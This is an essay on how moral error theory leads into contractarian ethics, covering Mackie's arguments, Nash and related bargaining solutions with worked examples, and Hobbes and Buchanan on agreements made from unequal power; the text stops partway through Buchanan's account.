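# Morality as an invented bargain: contractarian foundations for values after error theory

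## What error theory leaves open, and how bargaining theory works

Moral error theory is the view that ordinary moral claims presuppose objective values, that no such values exist, and that the claims are therefore untrue. On this view, calling theft wrong is the same kind of mistake as calling a neighbor a witch, because each word attributes a property that nothing has. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie named the theory and gave its best-known defense in *Ethics* (1977).

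Error theory concerns the status of moral claims and leaves open what people who accept it should do with the morality they already have. One answer is that morality is something people make to live together, and that its content should come from terms each of them has reason to accept. Contractarianism is the version of this answer in which moral rules get their content and authority from terms that self-interested parties would accept because each gains by them. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*, in which the character Glaucon describes morality as a compromise among people who would like to wrong others with impunity and who fear suffering wrongs they cannot avenge. Modern contractarians often use bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, to work out which terms the parties would accept.

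### Mackie's two arguments

An objective value, in Mackie's sense, is a requirement that holds regardless of what anyone wants or believes and what rules a society has set up. As Moberger (2017) observes in *Not Just Errors*, Mackie struggled to define the notion, but one formula is fairly clear: such requirements "simply are there, in the nature of things", and not even God issues them. "Go to bed now" is normally advice that no longer applies if the listener doesn't want to sleep well, and philosophers call it a hypothetical imperative. "Don't murder children" is a categorical imperative, which applies even to someone who enjoys murder. Mackie thought that people ordinarily claim this unconditional authority for their moral judgments, and that nothing in the world supports the claim.

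One of Mackie's arguments starts from the fact that moral views vary enormously between societies and moral disputes are unusually hard to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* gives his example of two cultures with opposed views of monogamy. It seems likelier that monogamy developed in one culture and not the other for ordinary historical reasons, and that people came to approve of what they already did, than that one culture has access to facts about marriage that the other lacks. Disagreement by itself would prove little, since people also disagreed for centuries about the age of the Earth. Mackie claims that differences in ways of life explain moral disagreement better than unequal access to moral facts does. Opponents reply that much of the disagreement is shallow and conceals shared principles, or they accept that the disagreement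 is real and dispute his explanation.

Mackie relied more on the argument from queerness, which holds that objective values would have to be utterly unlike anything else known to exist. One of his examples is Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who grasps that a thing is good in this sense immediately feels moved to pursue it. Another is Samuel Clarke's eighteenth-century view that a situation could have a demand for a certain action built into it. People would also need a special faculty to detect such things, though that worry has force only if the values are strange to begin with. Psychologists and sociologists can describe people who want things and societies that demand things, but their descriptions have no place for a demand that belongs to the situation itself and that nobody makes.

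Many moral realists reply that morality does not depend on demands of this sort. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, describes naturalists who agree with Mackie that all real requirements depend on people's desires, but who hold that moral words have always referred to those requirements. The dispute is then about what moral words mean, and Mackie could be wrong about that but right about what the world contains. Newer defenses of error theory have also been criticized. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, rejects three arguments by Joyce, the theory's most prominent living defender, one of them because it presupposes that all facts are physical.

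Mackie accepted that some demands apply to people whatever they want. The rules of chess require a player to move the bishop diagonally whether or not it suits her, and the rules of promising require someone who has promised to pay to do so. Such demands depend on institutions, meaning sets of rules that people maintain by following them and condemning those who do not. Mackie thought that even the reason to help a stranger in agony depends on an institution. The error is to suppose that some requirements hold independently of every institution. His argument therefore leaves human institutions intact, but he conceded that logic never obliges anyone to commit to them. Someone who asks why she should join one needs an answer that appeals to her own aims.

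### What error theorists propose to do next

Philosophers call this the "now what" problem, after Lutz's (2014) *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*. An error theorist cannot answer it by saying what people morally ought to do, so Lutz relies on instrumental reasons, which depend on what a person already wants. The question is then which policy toward moral talk best serves people, given that they want true beliefs, friends and a life without murder.

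Abolitionists would drop moral talk altogether. Kalf (2023), in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*, explains that they think moralizing inflames disputes, makes compromise harder and protects the status quo against useful reform. Morris (2025), in *Morality*, adds survey evidence from Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Support for violence was above average in seven of the ten countries where people emphasized morality most, and below average in eight of the ten where they emphasized it least. This is a correlation across 33 countries, and the causation could easily run the other way, with people in dangerous places moralizing more because they have more to fear.

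Fictionalists such as Joyce would keep using moral language without believing moral claims. They would pretend that stealing is wrong, and the pretense is supposed to strengthen self-control when they are tempted. Lutz objects that someone who decides whether to steal based on what she knows is a fiction is like a theatergoer who runs on stage to save the princess. Conservationists such as Jonas Olson would keep believing in right and wrong and reserve error theory for philosophical discussion. Lutz objects that this requires believing contradictory things.

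Lutz himself would rebuild morality by keeping its vocabulary and attaching it to something real. In his main example, "murder is wrong" comes to mean that the speaker disapproves of murder. Kalf reads Mackie as a rebuilder too.

However, personal disapproval is a weak foundation for rules between people. Zhao (2022), in *The Goal Problem in the "Now What" Problem*, notes that one person's disapproval of lying gives a neighbor who does not care about it no reason to be honest. Zhao also objects more broadly that each proposal assumes normal people share a certain set of goals, when they may not. In Zhao's example, George is so blunt that he would rather abandon moral words than use them in a private sense, so he has good reason to be an abolitionist. Peter believes whatever comforts him and finds morality comforting, so he has good reason to be a conservationist. Philosophers have mostly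 guessed at what goals people have, which is an empirical question.

### Why agreement attracts those who rebuild

George and Peter can reach an agreement without wanting the same things. Both would rather keep their property, so both can accept a rule against theft, each for his own reasons. The agreement needs only mutual advantage, which means that every party does better under it than without it. Because each party gains from the rule, each has a reason to want it in force that does not depend on the other's approval. Moehler adds that people who have agreed to the rules have no grounds for rejecting them as an imposition, because they made the rules themselves.

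Zhao's objection still partly applies. Each party must want something the others can supply, even if only peace, and a person who would do better without an agreement has no reason to join one. But the assumption that each of these people gains is much weaker than the assumption that normal people share this list of goals.

Fictionalists may also end up with a contractarian morality. Gerritsen (2022), in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, argues that people who keep morality only for its usefulness must also choose its content for its usefulness, and that this leads them close to the contractarianism of David Gauthier, the Canadian-American philosopher who wrote *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Joyce and Gauthier both argue from non-moral premises, recognize only reasons that come from a person's preferences, and locate the usefulness of morality in the gains from cooperation. Gauthier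 was not an error theorist, since he thought that genuine moral requirements exist and wanted to show why it is rational to obey them. Error theorists can still use his argument, because no step in it relies on a moral fact. Gerritsen concludes that a morality chosen this way will omit duties that most people recognize, such as those toward people who can offer nothing in return.

The word "contract" also covers a rival view, contractualism, which holds that moral rules are those that people can justify to each person as an equal, whatever that person's power. Contractualism descends from Immanuel Kant, and its leading modern defenders are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Contractarianism descends from Thomas Hobbes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists Gauthier, Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan on the Hobbesian side. The two views can disagree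 when a strong party holds out for most of the benefits. A contractarian asks whether the weak party would still gain by accepting, while a contractualist asks whether the strong party could justify the demand to the weak one, and may reject the deal even though both gain. Contractualism is harder for an error theorist to adopt, because it starts from the idea that people owe one another respect as equals, and an error theorist has to explain where that obligation comes from. Writers do not always keep the labels apart, and Moehler blames this inconsistency for much misplaced criticism.

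Contract theories also differ in whether they use the contract to explain morality or to justify it. Glaucon used it to explain how people came to have moral rules and why they follow them so unwillingly. Carole Pateman explains male dominance, and Charles Mills white supremacy, as an agreement that the beneficiaries made among themselves, and both condemn that agreement. Explaining rules in this way does not give anyone a reason to obey them.

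Writers who want the contract to justify rules face other difficulties. David Hume objected that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent. If the contract is hypothetical instead, it faces Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Gauthier answered by treating the contract as a thought experiment that shows which terms rational people would accept. Actual people, he argued, already have the same reasons to accept those terms. This answer works only as far as actual people resemble the imagined ones in what they want and in what they could get on their own.

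### The prisoner's dilemma

Agreements among self-interested people have a well-known problem. Suppose two farmers, A and B, agree not to steal from each other's fields. Each can keep the agreement or break it. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
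| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by stealing and 3 by refraining. If B steals, A gets 1 by stealing and 0 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by stealing, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both steal and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call a situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

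The move from 1 to 3 in the table shows why self-interested people want moral rules, and the 5 shows why they are tempted to break them. Glaucon made the same point with the story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He said that a just man who had the ring would steal like anyone else. A contractarian therefore has to show that the bargain is worth keeping even when nobody is looking, in addition to showing that every party gains from it.

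The table also leaves out the problem of choosing among agreements, because it contains only one way to cooperate. Real parties can usually choose among many agreements that are all better for everyone than no agreement, and they disagree about which to adopt. More land for A's sheep means less for B's wheat. Mutual advantage rules out agreements that leave somebody worse off, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining agreements to adopt.

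### The bargaining problem and three solutions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave that choice its standard mathematical form. A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could reach together and a fallback, or disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Each outcome is expressed as a pair of utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each party prefers it. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division of the gains from agreement, based on the possible outcomes and the fallback. Nash idealized the two bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences.

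The utilities come from each person's choices among gambles. These choices determine neither the zero point nor the size of the unit, much as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. Nash set each party's zero at the fallback and left the unit arbitrary. In his own example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. We can't conclude that Bill did better, because his units aren't comparable with Jack's.

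Nash then asked what a reasonable solution would look like, and imposed conditions:

- The parties do not settle on an outcome if another would give both of them more.
- If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.
- Changing the units of either party's utility does not change it either.

Only one rule satisfies them all. It picks the outcome with the largest Nash product, which is the parties' gains over their fallbacks multiplied together.

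The proof starts from the outcome with the largest product of gains, measured in units that make each party's gain exactly 1. No available outcome can then offer gains that total more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and otherwise the original one. The product of their expected gains would then exceed 1, which is impossible because the original outcome has the largest product. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains never total more than 2. In that set, symmetry and the condition that no gains are wasted require a gain of 1 for each party. By the condition about removing options, the choice stays the same when the extra outcomes are taken away.

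That condition has attracted the most doubt, because it makes the best result a party could have hoped for irrelevant if the party does not get it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a condition that leads to a different solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, explains that, given Nash's other conditions, Nash's solution is the only one that stays the same when unchosen options are removed, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only monotonic one. Monotonic means, roughly, that a party does not lose when new possibilities raise what it could get at every level of the other party's demand. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, belongs to the same family as the Kalai-Smorodinsky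 solution.

The egalitarian solution is simpler. It gives both parties the largest possible equal gains. Saglam credits Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) with identifying a set of conditions that only this solution satisfies, and associates the solution with Rawls.

### A worked case

Suppose a poor party and a rich party can divide 100 units of money if they agree on a division. If they do not agree, each gets nothing, so both fallbacks are zero. Call the poor party's share x. The rich party values its share, 100 − x, at face value. The poor party values its share at 5√x, so the first unit is worth 5 and the hundredth about 0.25.

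The Nash solution maximizes 5√x × (100 − x). The product peaks where 100 − x equals 2x, which gives the poor party 33 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 50 for the poor party (5√100) and 100 for the rich one. Setting 5√x / 50 equal to (100 − x) / 100 gives the poor party 38 units and each party about 62 percent of its maximum gain. The egalitarian solution sets 5√x equal to 100 − x, which gives the poor party 61 units and each party a gain of 39.

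| Solution | Poor party's share, both fallbacks zero | Poor party's share, rich party's fallback 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33 | 20 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38 | 23 |
| Egalitarian | 61 | 32 |

The Nash solution, the best known of the three, gives the poor party a third of the money, even though that party has more use for it. This is because each extra unit matters less to the poor party as its share grows. If the split is even and one unit moves from poor to rich, the poor party loses about 1 percent of its gain, while the rich party adds 2 percent to its own. The product of their gains rises, and further transfers keep raising it until the two percentages are equal, which happens when the poor party's share is about 33. If the poor party also valued money at face value, all three solutions would split the sum evenly.

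The choice of solution thus moves the poor party's share from a third of the money to more than three fifths, even though the people, their preferences and the sum are the same. Both parties gain from every one of these divisions. A theorist who says that morality consists of the terms rational parties would agree on still has to specify those terms, and to defend one solution against the others without appealing to a prior idea of fairness.

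The egalitarian solution looks the most generous to the poor party, but it assumes a common scale on which the two parties' gains can be compared. Suppose we record the poor party's utility as 10√x instead of 5√x, which by Nash's standards changes only the unit. The poor party's share stays at 33 under the Nash solution and 38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but falls from 61 to 38 under the egalitarian solution. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a division at the core of bargaining theory. For the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the utility numbers have no meaning beyond each person's own preferences, while for the egalitarian solution they must measure something real that people have in common. An error theorist who wants the egalitarian result needs to find that scale among the natural facts or explain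 how the parties came to agree on one.

If the rich party's fallback rises to 40, perhaps because it has another buyer or savings to live on, it will accept nothing below 40. Its gain from agreement is then 60 − x, and only 60 units remain to bargain over. The poor party's circumstances haven't changed, but its share drops to 20 under Nash, 23 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 32 under the egalitarian solution. Its share falls the most under the egalitarian solution here, because that solution equalizes gains measured from unequal starting points. The rich party has gained bargaining power, the ability to get agreement on its own terms, which grows as a party's fallback improves and its need for the agreement shrinks.

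A fallback of 40 has the same effect in the formula whether the rich party earned the money, inherited it or took it by force before the talks began. Rawls warned that an agreement with no limits on the starting point would distribute benefits "to each according to his threat advantage". A contractarian can respond by limiting which fallbacks count. But if the limit is a moral rule, part of morality existed before anyone bargained, and the agreement doesn't explain where that part comes from.

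## Mackie: morality as something people make

After arguing that there are no objective values, Mackie used the second part of *Ethics* to work out what morality should contain. In its opening chapter, "The Object of Morality", he argued that the purpose of moral rules is to reduce the harm that results from people's limited resources and limited sympathy for one another. If so, people can judge the rules by how well they serve that purpose, and can change them, without believing that anything beyond human practice makes them correct.

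### Limited resources and limited sympathies

Mackie took this picture from four earlier writers. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras tells a myth in which early humans gather in cities for safety from wild animals, but wrong one another and scatter until Zeus sends them justice and respect for others. Thomas Hobbes argued that without enforced rules, even people who want only safety have reason to strike first. David Hume argued that justice arises because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. If either were unlimited, nobody would need rules about property. The Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock, whose 1971 book has the same title as Mackie's chapter, held that human affairs tend to go badly because resources, knowledge, intelligence and sympathy are all limited. He thought morality could do most about limited sympathy.

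Mackie agreed. In a passage that Moberger quotes, he says that people are sometimes actively malevolent, but even when they aren't, they almost always care more about their own ends than about helping one another. He says morality's main function is to counteract this.

The word "morality" also covers much that has no such function, so Mackie distinguished two senses. Ridge (2020) quotes his definitions in *Reinventing Ethics*. In the broad sense, a person's morality is whatever principles he allows ultimately to guide his choices, such as a monk's ideal of solitude. In the narrow sense, morality is a set of limits on how people may act, such as a rule against taking a neighbor's tools. These limits exist mainly to protect other people's interests, and the person acting feels them as a check on his own inclinations.

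Mackie expected people's broad moralities to differ and saw no need for them to agree. But a narrow morality has to be shared, because a rule protects the neighbor's tools only if the people around him recognize it. "Privately imagined rules or principles of action are worthless," Mackie wrote. His plan to remake morality concerns the narrow kind, though Ridge adds that it also has to fit most people's broad moralities, since few would follow rules that violated their deepest principles. Mackie therefore relied on values that nearly everyone holds, such as avoiding pain.

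### Tom and Dan

Limited sympathy does more damage because people who look after themselves can fail even at that. Mackie showed how with a story about two soldiers, Tom and Dan. They guard separate posts as the enemy approaches, and each must decide whether to stay or run. *The Moral Game* (2011), a blog post that retells the story with other names, describes the outcomes. If both stay, they have a good chance of surviving. If both run, the enemy overruns the position and may capture or kill them. If only one runs, he will probably escape while the other holds the enemy off and probably dies.

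Suppose each man has a 70 percent chance of surviving if both stay and a 40 percent chance if both run. If only one runs, his chance is 90 percent and the other's is 10 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Running raises Tom's chance by 20 points if Dan stays and by 30 if Dan runs, and the same is true for Dan. So both run, and each has a 40 percent chance when both could have had 70. Neither man has reasoned badly or wishes the other harm.

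Both soldiers would be safer if someone had chained them to their posts. Being too ashamed to desert would hold a soldier in place in much the same way, which is why self-interested people could want a code of honor that binds them as well as their comrades. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker, 2019) quotes the lesson Mackie drew from Hobbes, Hume and others who reasoned this way, that the notion of obligation has practical value as "an invisible and indeed fictitious tie or bond".

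The tie has to be stronger if Tom expects Dan to run than if he expects him to stay. Suppose that the shame of running matters as much to Tom as losing 25 percentage points of his chance of survival. He will stay if he expects Dan to stay, because running would gain him only 20 points, but he will run if he expects Dan to run, because running would then gain him 30. Only shame worth more than 30 points would keep him at his post whatever Dan did, and it would leave him with a 10 percent chance of survival if Dan had no shame at all. A moderate sense of honor therefore works only among people who expect it of one another.

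### Rules that nobody designed

Mackie counted himself among the philosophers who see morality as the product of some kind of natural evolution, so the subtitle of *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* need not mean that anyone deliberately drew up the rules. Hume had already described how people can create a convention without doing so. Two men rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm because each does better by matching the other, though neither has promised anything. A year after *Ethics*, Mackie looked at how morality might evolve.

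Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, borrowed an example from *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dangerous ticks infest a species of bird. A bird can remove them from most of its body with its beak, but it needs another bird to clean the top of its head. Dawkins imagined three inherited ways of behaving, which he called strategies:

- Sucker grooms any bird that needs it.
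- Cheat accepts grooming and never returns it.
- Grudger grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it, but never again grooms a bird that failed to return the favor.

In a population of only suckers and cheats, the cheats leave more offspring because they get their heads cleaned without spending time cleaning others. The suckers gradually disappear. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable, relative to certain alternatives, if it survives indefinitely in competition with them. Cheat is stable against Sucker in this sense, even though the ticks may then kill all the remaining birds, whereas a population of suckers would have survived.

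Once grudgers are added, both Cheat and Grudger are stable, and the outcome depends on the starting mix. If there are few grudgers, the cheats eliminate everyone else. Above a critical proportion of grudgers, the cheats first wipe out the suckers and then die out because they have nobody left to exploit.

Reciprocity is easier to establish among birds that keep meeting, because grudgers can then do better than cheats while making up a smaller proportion of the population. Suppose that the suckers have already gone, that a bird gains 5 from being groomed and loses 1 by grooming another, and that both birds need grooming at each meeting. A grudger loses 1 to each cheat, once, and gains 4 every time it meets another grudger. A cheat gains 5 from each grudger, once. If every pair of birds meets twice, grudgers do better than cheats when they make up more than a quarter of the population. If every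 pair meets six times, they need only more than 5 percent.

Dawkins had argued that natural selection does not favor traits for their benefit to a group, since cheats can always spread within it. Mackie thought this example supplied an exception. If the birds live in isolated regions, some regions will end up with only cheats and others with only grudgers. The ticks then wipe out the cheat populations, and grudgers can resettle the empty regions. Mackie admitted that such cases are unusual. Dawkins, who commented on a draft, agreed that they were possible but stressed how much they depend on isolation.

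Mackie thought that people mostly behave like grudgers, or reciprocal altruists. They repay good with good and harm with harm, which he noted is what one old definition of justice recommends. Socrates and Jesus recommended repaying evil with good, which is close to the model's Sucker strategy. In the model, generous birds help cheats multiply, and the cheats may then become numerous enough to wipe out the grudgers as well. Mackie remarked that this seemed to support Nietzsche's complaints about Christian morality. But he doubted that the danger was serious in practice, because reciprocity still dominated every human society after two thousand years of contrary preaching, and both saints and thorough cheats were rare.

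Mackie was careful not to conclude too much from the story about birds, since nothing about what people ought to do follows directly from how animals behave. Evolution might explain how people came to have moral rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are good for them. Following Dawkins, he noted that an idea or custom can spread just because people readily copy it, whether or not it benefits them or their society. An old moral rule may therefore be useless or harmful. Still, he hoped that evolutionary games would be as instructive for moral philosophy as the prisoner's dilemma had been, and the economist Ken Binmore later built a theory of fairness on that idea.

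### Those who cannot return a favor

Mackie described reciprocal altruism as helping those, and only those, who help you. A bird that would return a favor but can't therefore fares badly in the grooming model. If its beak were damaged, each grudger would groom it once and then stop, because grudgers respond to the missing favor, whatever the reason for it.

Some helpless creatures get care through kinship instead. Genes that lead parents to look after their young tend to spread because the young carry copies of them, and the same is true to a lesser extent of care for siblings. Mackie used C. D. Broad's term "self-referential altruism" for this kind of concern, which depends on how the other person is related to oneself. It protects a person's own infant, but it does much less for a stranger with a severe disability and nothing obvious for an animal. People may also care about strangers and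 animals as part of their morality in the broad sense, but Mackie expected people's values to vary there, so this protection is less secure than a rule that everyone has a reason to support.

### Which parts to remake

Mackie wrote that "morality is not to be discovered but to be made," and he denied that people had finished making it long ago, since parts of it may need to be remade. Ridge reports that Mackie considered the duty to keep promises worth preserving but thought patriotism, as a virtue, may have outlived its usefulness.

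Both examples fit Mackie's view of what morality is for. Promises let people rely on one another even when they have little sympathy for each other, as Tom and Dan could if each had given his word and felt bound by it. Patriotism extends people's sympathies to millions of compatriots they will never meet, but it can also make them more willing to fight foreigners. Whether the first effect still outweighs the second is an empirical question, and the answer may change with the weapons countries have.

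Mackie also thought that human nature limits what a new morality can demand. A review in The New York Review of Books describes his aim as finding acceptable constraints on action, given certain fairly permanent tendencies in human motivation. He rejected utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, partly because it requires people to depart too far from what they see as their own interests. Utilitarians and philosophers who believe in strict duties disagree about whether people must always produce the best results or must sometimes follow a rule regardless. Berker explains that Mackie thought this question misleading because neither requirement exists objectively. Mackie asked instead which guides to conduct we want people to adopt, and whether these should all be goals to promote. His own answer combined such goals with rules about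 particular kinds of act.

### Did Mackie contradict himself?

If all moral claims are untrue, it is odd to then recommend some of them. Gilbert Harman joked that it was as if Mackie had proved that God does not exist and then asked whether He is wise and loving. Philosophers have tried to resolve the contradiction in several ways, and they disagree about how much of ordinary morality Mackie meant to reject.

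| Reading of Mackie | Are today's moral judgments true? | What he wants people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fictionalist (Joyce) | No | Keep making moral claims as a kind of make-believe |
| Conservationist (Olson) | No | Keep believing them outside philosophical discussion |
| Conceptual pruning (Moberger, Ridge) | Mostly not, but some are | Use moral words only in senses that do not assume objective values |
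| Subjectivist (Berker) | They can be, despite a false assumption | Drop the assumption and decide which rules to adopt |

Joyce's evidence is the last page of *Ethics*, where Mackie uses the phrase "useful fiction". But Ridge and Berker both point out that the fiction in that sentence is the objectification of values, the habit of treating them as objective. Mackie was describing a mistake that people already make, and he went on to question whether exposing it would be dangerous. Elsewhere he hoped that people could settle moral issues without appealing to "mythical objective values". Joyce might find better support in Mackie's phrase about the "fictitious tie" of obligation. Berker replies that Mackie was calling the image of someone being physically tied down fictitious, not the obligation itself. That reply is a little strained, since Mackie was discussing the notion of obligation. Still,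 saying that a notion helps soldiers hold their posts does not amount to advising people to pretend that they have obligations.

Conservationists can point out that Mackie treated the status of morality and its content as independent questions, and that he thought people could hold contradictory beliefs. But he described his project as conceptual reform, which suggests that he wanted people to change how they think about morality as well as which rules they follow. A conservationist could answer that he wanted to reform only the rules. However, Mackie also wrote that people are more likely to get morality's benefits without its disadvantages if they see through its claim to objective authority, and it is hard to see through a claim while still believing it.

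Moberger noticed that Mackie nearly always qualified his claim that moral judgments are in error, using "many", "most people" or "ordinarily". On Moberger's reading, people already use moral words in two ways, and only one of them assumes objective values. Ridge compares moral words to the word "luck". Some people mistakenly think luck is a lasting quality that makes a gambler likely to win tomorrow. Others mean only that he has done better than anyone could have predicted. Some gamblers really are lucky in this second sense, so we can keep it and drop the first.

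Mackie's own moral example is a court that convicts a man it knows to be innocent. The court acts unjustly because its verdict conflicts with the law and the facts, whether or not there are objective values. In the same way, "breaking promises is wrong" can be a true statement about the rules of a moral institution, made by someone who supports those rules.

Kalf objects that Mackie wanted to change the content of morality, which pruning the existing concepts would not do. Ridge answers that Parliament can change what is legal in Scotland without changing what "legal" means. Likewise, if a society stopped encouraging patriotism, "patriotism is a virtue" would become false there, though its meaning would not change.

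Berker goes further than Moberger and Ridge. He counts 46 places in the first chapter where Mackie denies that there are objective values and 14 where he denies that there are objective moral values, but none where he denies that there are moral values. Berker concludes that Mackie rejected only the assumption that values are objective, and that ordinary moral judgments can be true even when they carry that assumption. Similarly, people may assume that redness is in a shovel just as it looks, and physics may show that they are wrong, but it is still true that the shovel is red. If Berker is right, Mackie was not an error theorist in the modern sense, even though he introduced the term.

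Berker admits that some evidence points the other way, including Mackie's own name for his view, "moral skepticism". He also finds the resulting position vague, because Mackie never explained which attitudes create moral standards or what happens when people adopt standards that conflict. In *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, Lossau suggests that Mackie took no position on whether people can make moral judgments without assuming objective value, because his argument did not depend on the answer.

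The pruning and subjectivist readings fit the text better than the other two. They differ over how much of today's moral talk is true, but under both, people can truthfully state the rules of a remade morality, so Mackie can recommend those rules without contradicting himself.

### What reason is left for remaking morality

Ridge mentions the code of Russian organized crime, which requires some things and forbids others, though most people have no reason to care what it requires. If moral claims are only claims about an institution's rules, Mackie has to explain why anyone should care more about his proposals than about that code.

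According to Ridge, Mackie's reasons were mostly prudential, meaning that they appeal to each person's long-term interest. Everyone does better if there is some moral system, so a person who dislikes the existing one should try to modify it rather than destroy it. Having a conscience also benefits a person, because people avoid those who lack one and few amoralists can hide what they are. Someone who already has a conscience will usually do best to obey it, since he will have to live with it afterward. Mackie admitted that morality would still conflict with some people's interests, perhaps often.

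The argument about living with one's conscience works only for people who have one. It gives no reason to acquire a conscience, so parents who want their child to prosper would have to rely on the claim that other people detect and avoid shameless people.

Mackie did not think reason requires people to be prudent either. In his view, someone who does not care what happens to him next year makes no logical mistake, and prudence is rational for most people only because they care about their future. The reasons for remaking morality therefore depend on what people now want. Ridge thinks this is enough to distinguish Mackie's proposals from the thieves' code, since nearly everyone wants to be safe and well in the future, but he grants that the underlying theory of rationality is controversial.

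Mackie defended particular virtues in a similar way. Dearden's *Error and Ignorance in Ethics* quotes Mackie's remark that courage is a kind of strength, because it makes people more likely to achieve whatever they set out to do. This reason for being courageous applies to people with any aims, including cruel ones. Mackie would also have trouble ruling out a morality that suited a cruel majority, because he could not say that some wants are objectively better than others.

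People's wants also conflict in less extreme cases. A landowner and a farmhand both gain from having some rules about property, and each has a prudential reason to change the existing ones, but the landowner wants higher rents and the farmhand wants higher wages. Mackie's appeal to self-interest gives both a reason to want a morality, but they still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

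## Hobbes and James Buchanan: agreement from whatever power people hold

We can work out what the landowner and the farmhand would agree on by letting each bargain with whatever power he has. Thomas Hobbes took this approach in the seventeenth century, and the American economist James Buchanan revived it in the 1970s. Neither restricted how the parties could have acquired their fallbacks. Both thought that the agreement creates people's rights, so nobody has prior rights that could limit it.

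### The state of nature

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asked how people would live in what philosophers now call the state of nature, where no government could make them keep the peace. He thought they would quarrel for gain, because they want the same scarce things; for safety, because someone who expects an attack does well to strike first; and for glory, sometimes over a smile or a difference of opinion. He called the result a war of everyone against everyone. By war he meant any period in which everyone knows that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting at the moment. Few people would plant crops or build anything, because someone else would probably take what they produced. As evidence that people distrust one another, Hobbes pointed out that they lock their chests even inside their own houses.

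The war has no natural winner because people are roughly equal. "The weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest," Hobbes wrote, through a secret plot or by joining forces with others. He knew that people differ in strength and wit, but he thought that, since even the strongest man has to sleep, no difference is large enough to make anybody safe.

Everyone therefore has a reason to want peace, and Hobbes's "laws of nature" are the terms on which people can get it. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of it, and otherwise to defend oneself by any means. The second is to give up the liberty to take whatever one wants, provided that others do the same, and to keep only as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. The third is to keep covenants, to which a character Hobbes called the Foole objects that breaking one sometimes pays. An error theorist can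 accept these laws, because Hobbes presented them as conclusions about how to stay alive. He also held that "nothing can be unjust" in the state of nature.

Much of this depends on rough equality. Hobbes's ninth law requires people to acknowledge one another as equals. He argues that if people are equal, they should admit it, and if they are not, those who believe they are equal will still refuse to make peace on any other terms, so the rest have to treat them as equals anyway. The law thus depends on what terms people will insist on, and it lapses if some of them are too weak to insist.

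Hobbes's war of everyone against everyone depends on people having roughly equal power, since people who had no chance against a stronger neighbor would submit to him instead of fighting. His claim that everyone needs a peace agreement depends on it too. Hobbes accepted this when he discussed God's right to rule, writing that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to govern everyone else as he saw fit. When power is very unequal, his argument still shows only that people compete for scarce things and can't safely rely on promises that nobody enforces.

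### Why Hobbes's parties give up so much

In Hobbes's account, people make their covenant with one another, not with their ruler. Each agrees to obey the same person or assembly if the others do too. The ruler, whom Hobbes called the sovereign, promises nothing and so can't break the agreement. The sovereign makes the laws, settles disputes, commands the army and decides which opinions people may publish. Subjects keep little beyond the right to resist someone who is trying to kill them.

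Hobbes thought any smaller transfer would fail. If subjects could disobey whenever the sovereign exceeded his powers, someone would have to judge whether he had. Letting each subject judge for himself would bring back the quarrels they were trying to escape. If they appointed a higher judge, he would be the real sovereign, and the same question would arise about him. Hobbes thought splitting the powers between a king and a parliament would fail too, and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that they were split.

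People who expect early and violent death without a government will find almost any government an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractarianism points out that a bad enough starting point may lead a contractarian to endorse totalitarian rule. The philosopher Jean Hampton called Hobbes's agreement an "alienation contract", because people permanently give away their right to judge and defend their own cases. Hobbes also treated promises made under threat as binding. In his view, a defeated man who promises obedience in return for his life owes that obedience, but a captive in chains, who has promised nothing, does not.

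The covenant also ends the equality of power that led people to agree to it, because subjects who were once a danger to everyone around them now face a ruler with an army.

### Buchanan's natural distribution

Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, set out to derive property and law without assuming that people are equal. He imagined two people, A and B, on an island without rules. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other. They adjust until neither can do better by changing his own behavior. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution, a term he took from his colleague Winston Bush. In one of his examples, A ends up with 10 units of goods and B with 2, after subtracting what each puts into the conflict.

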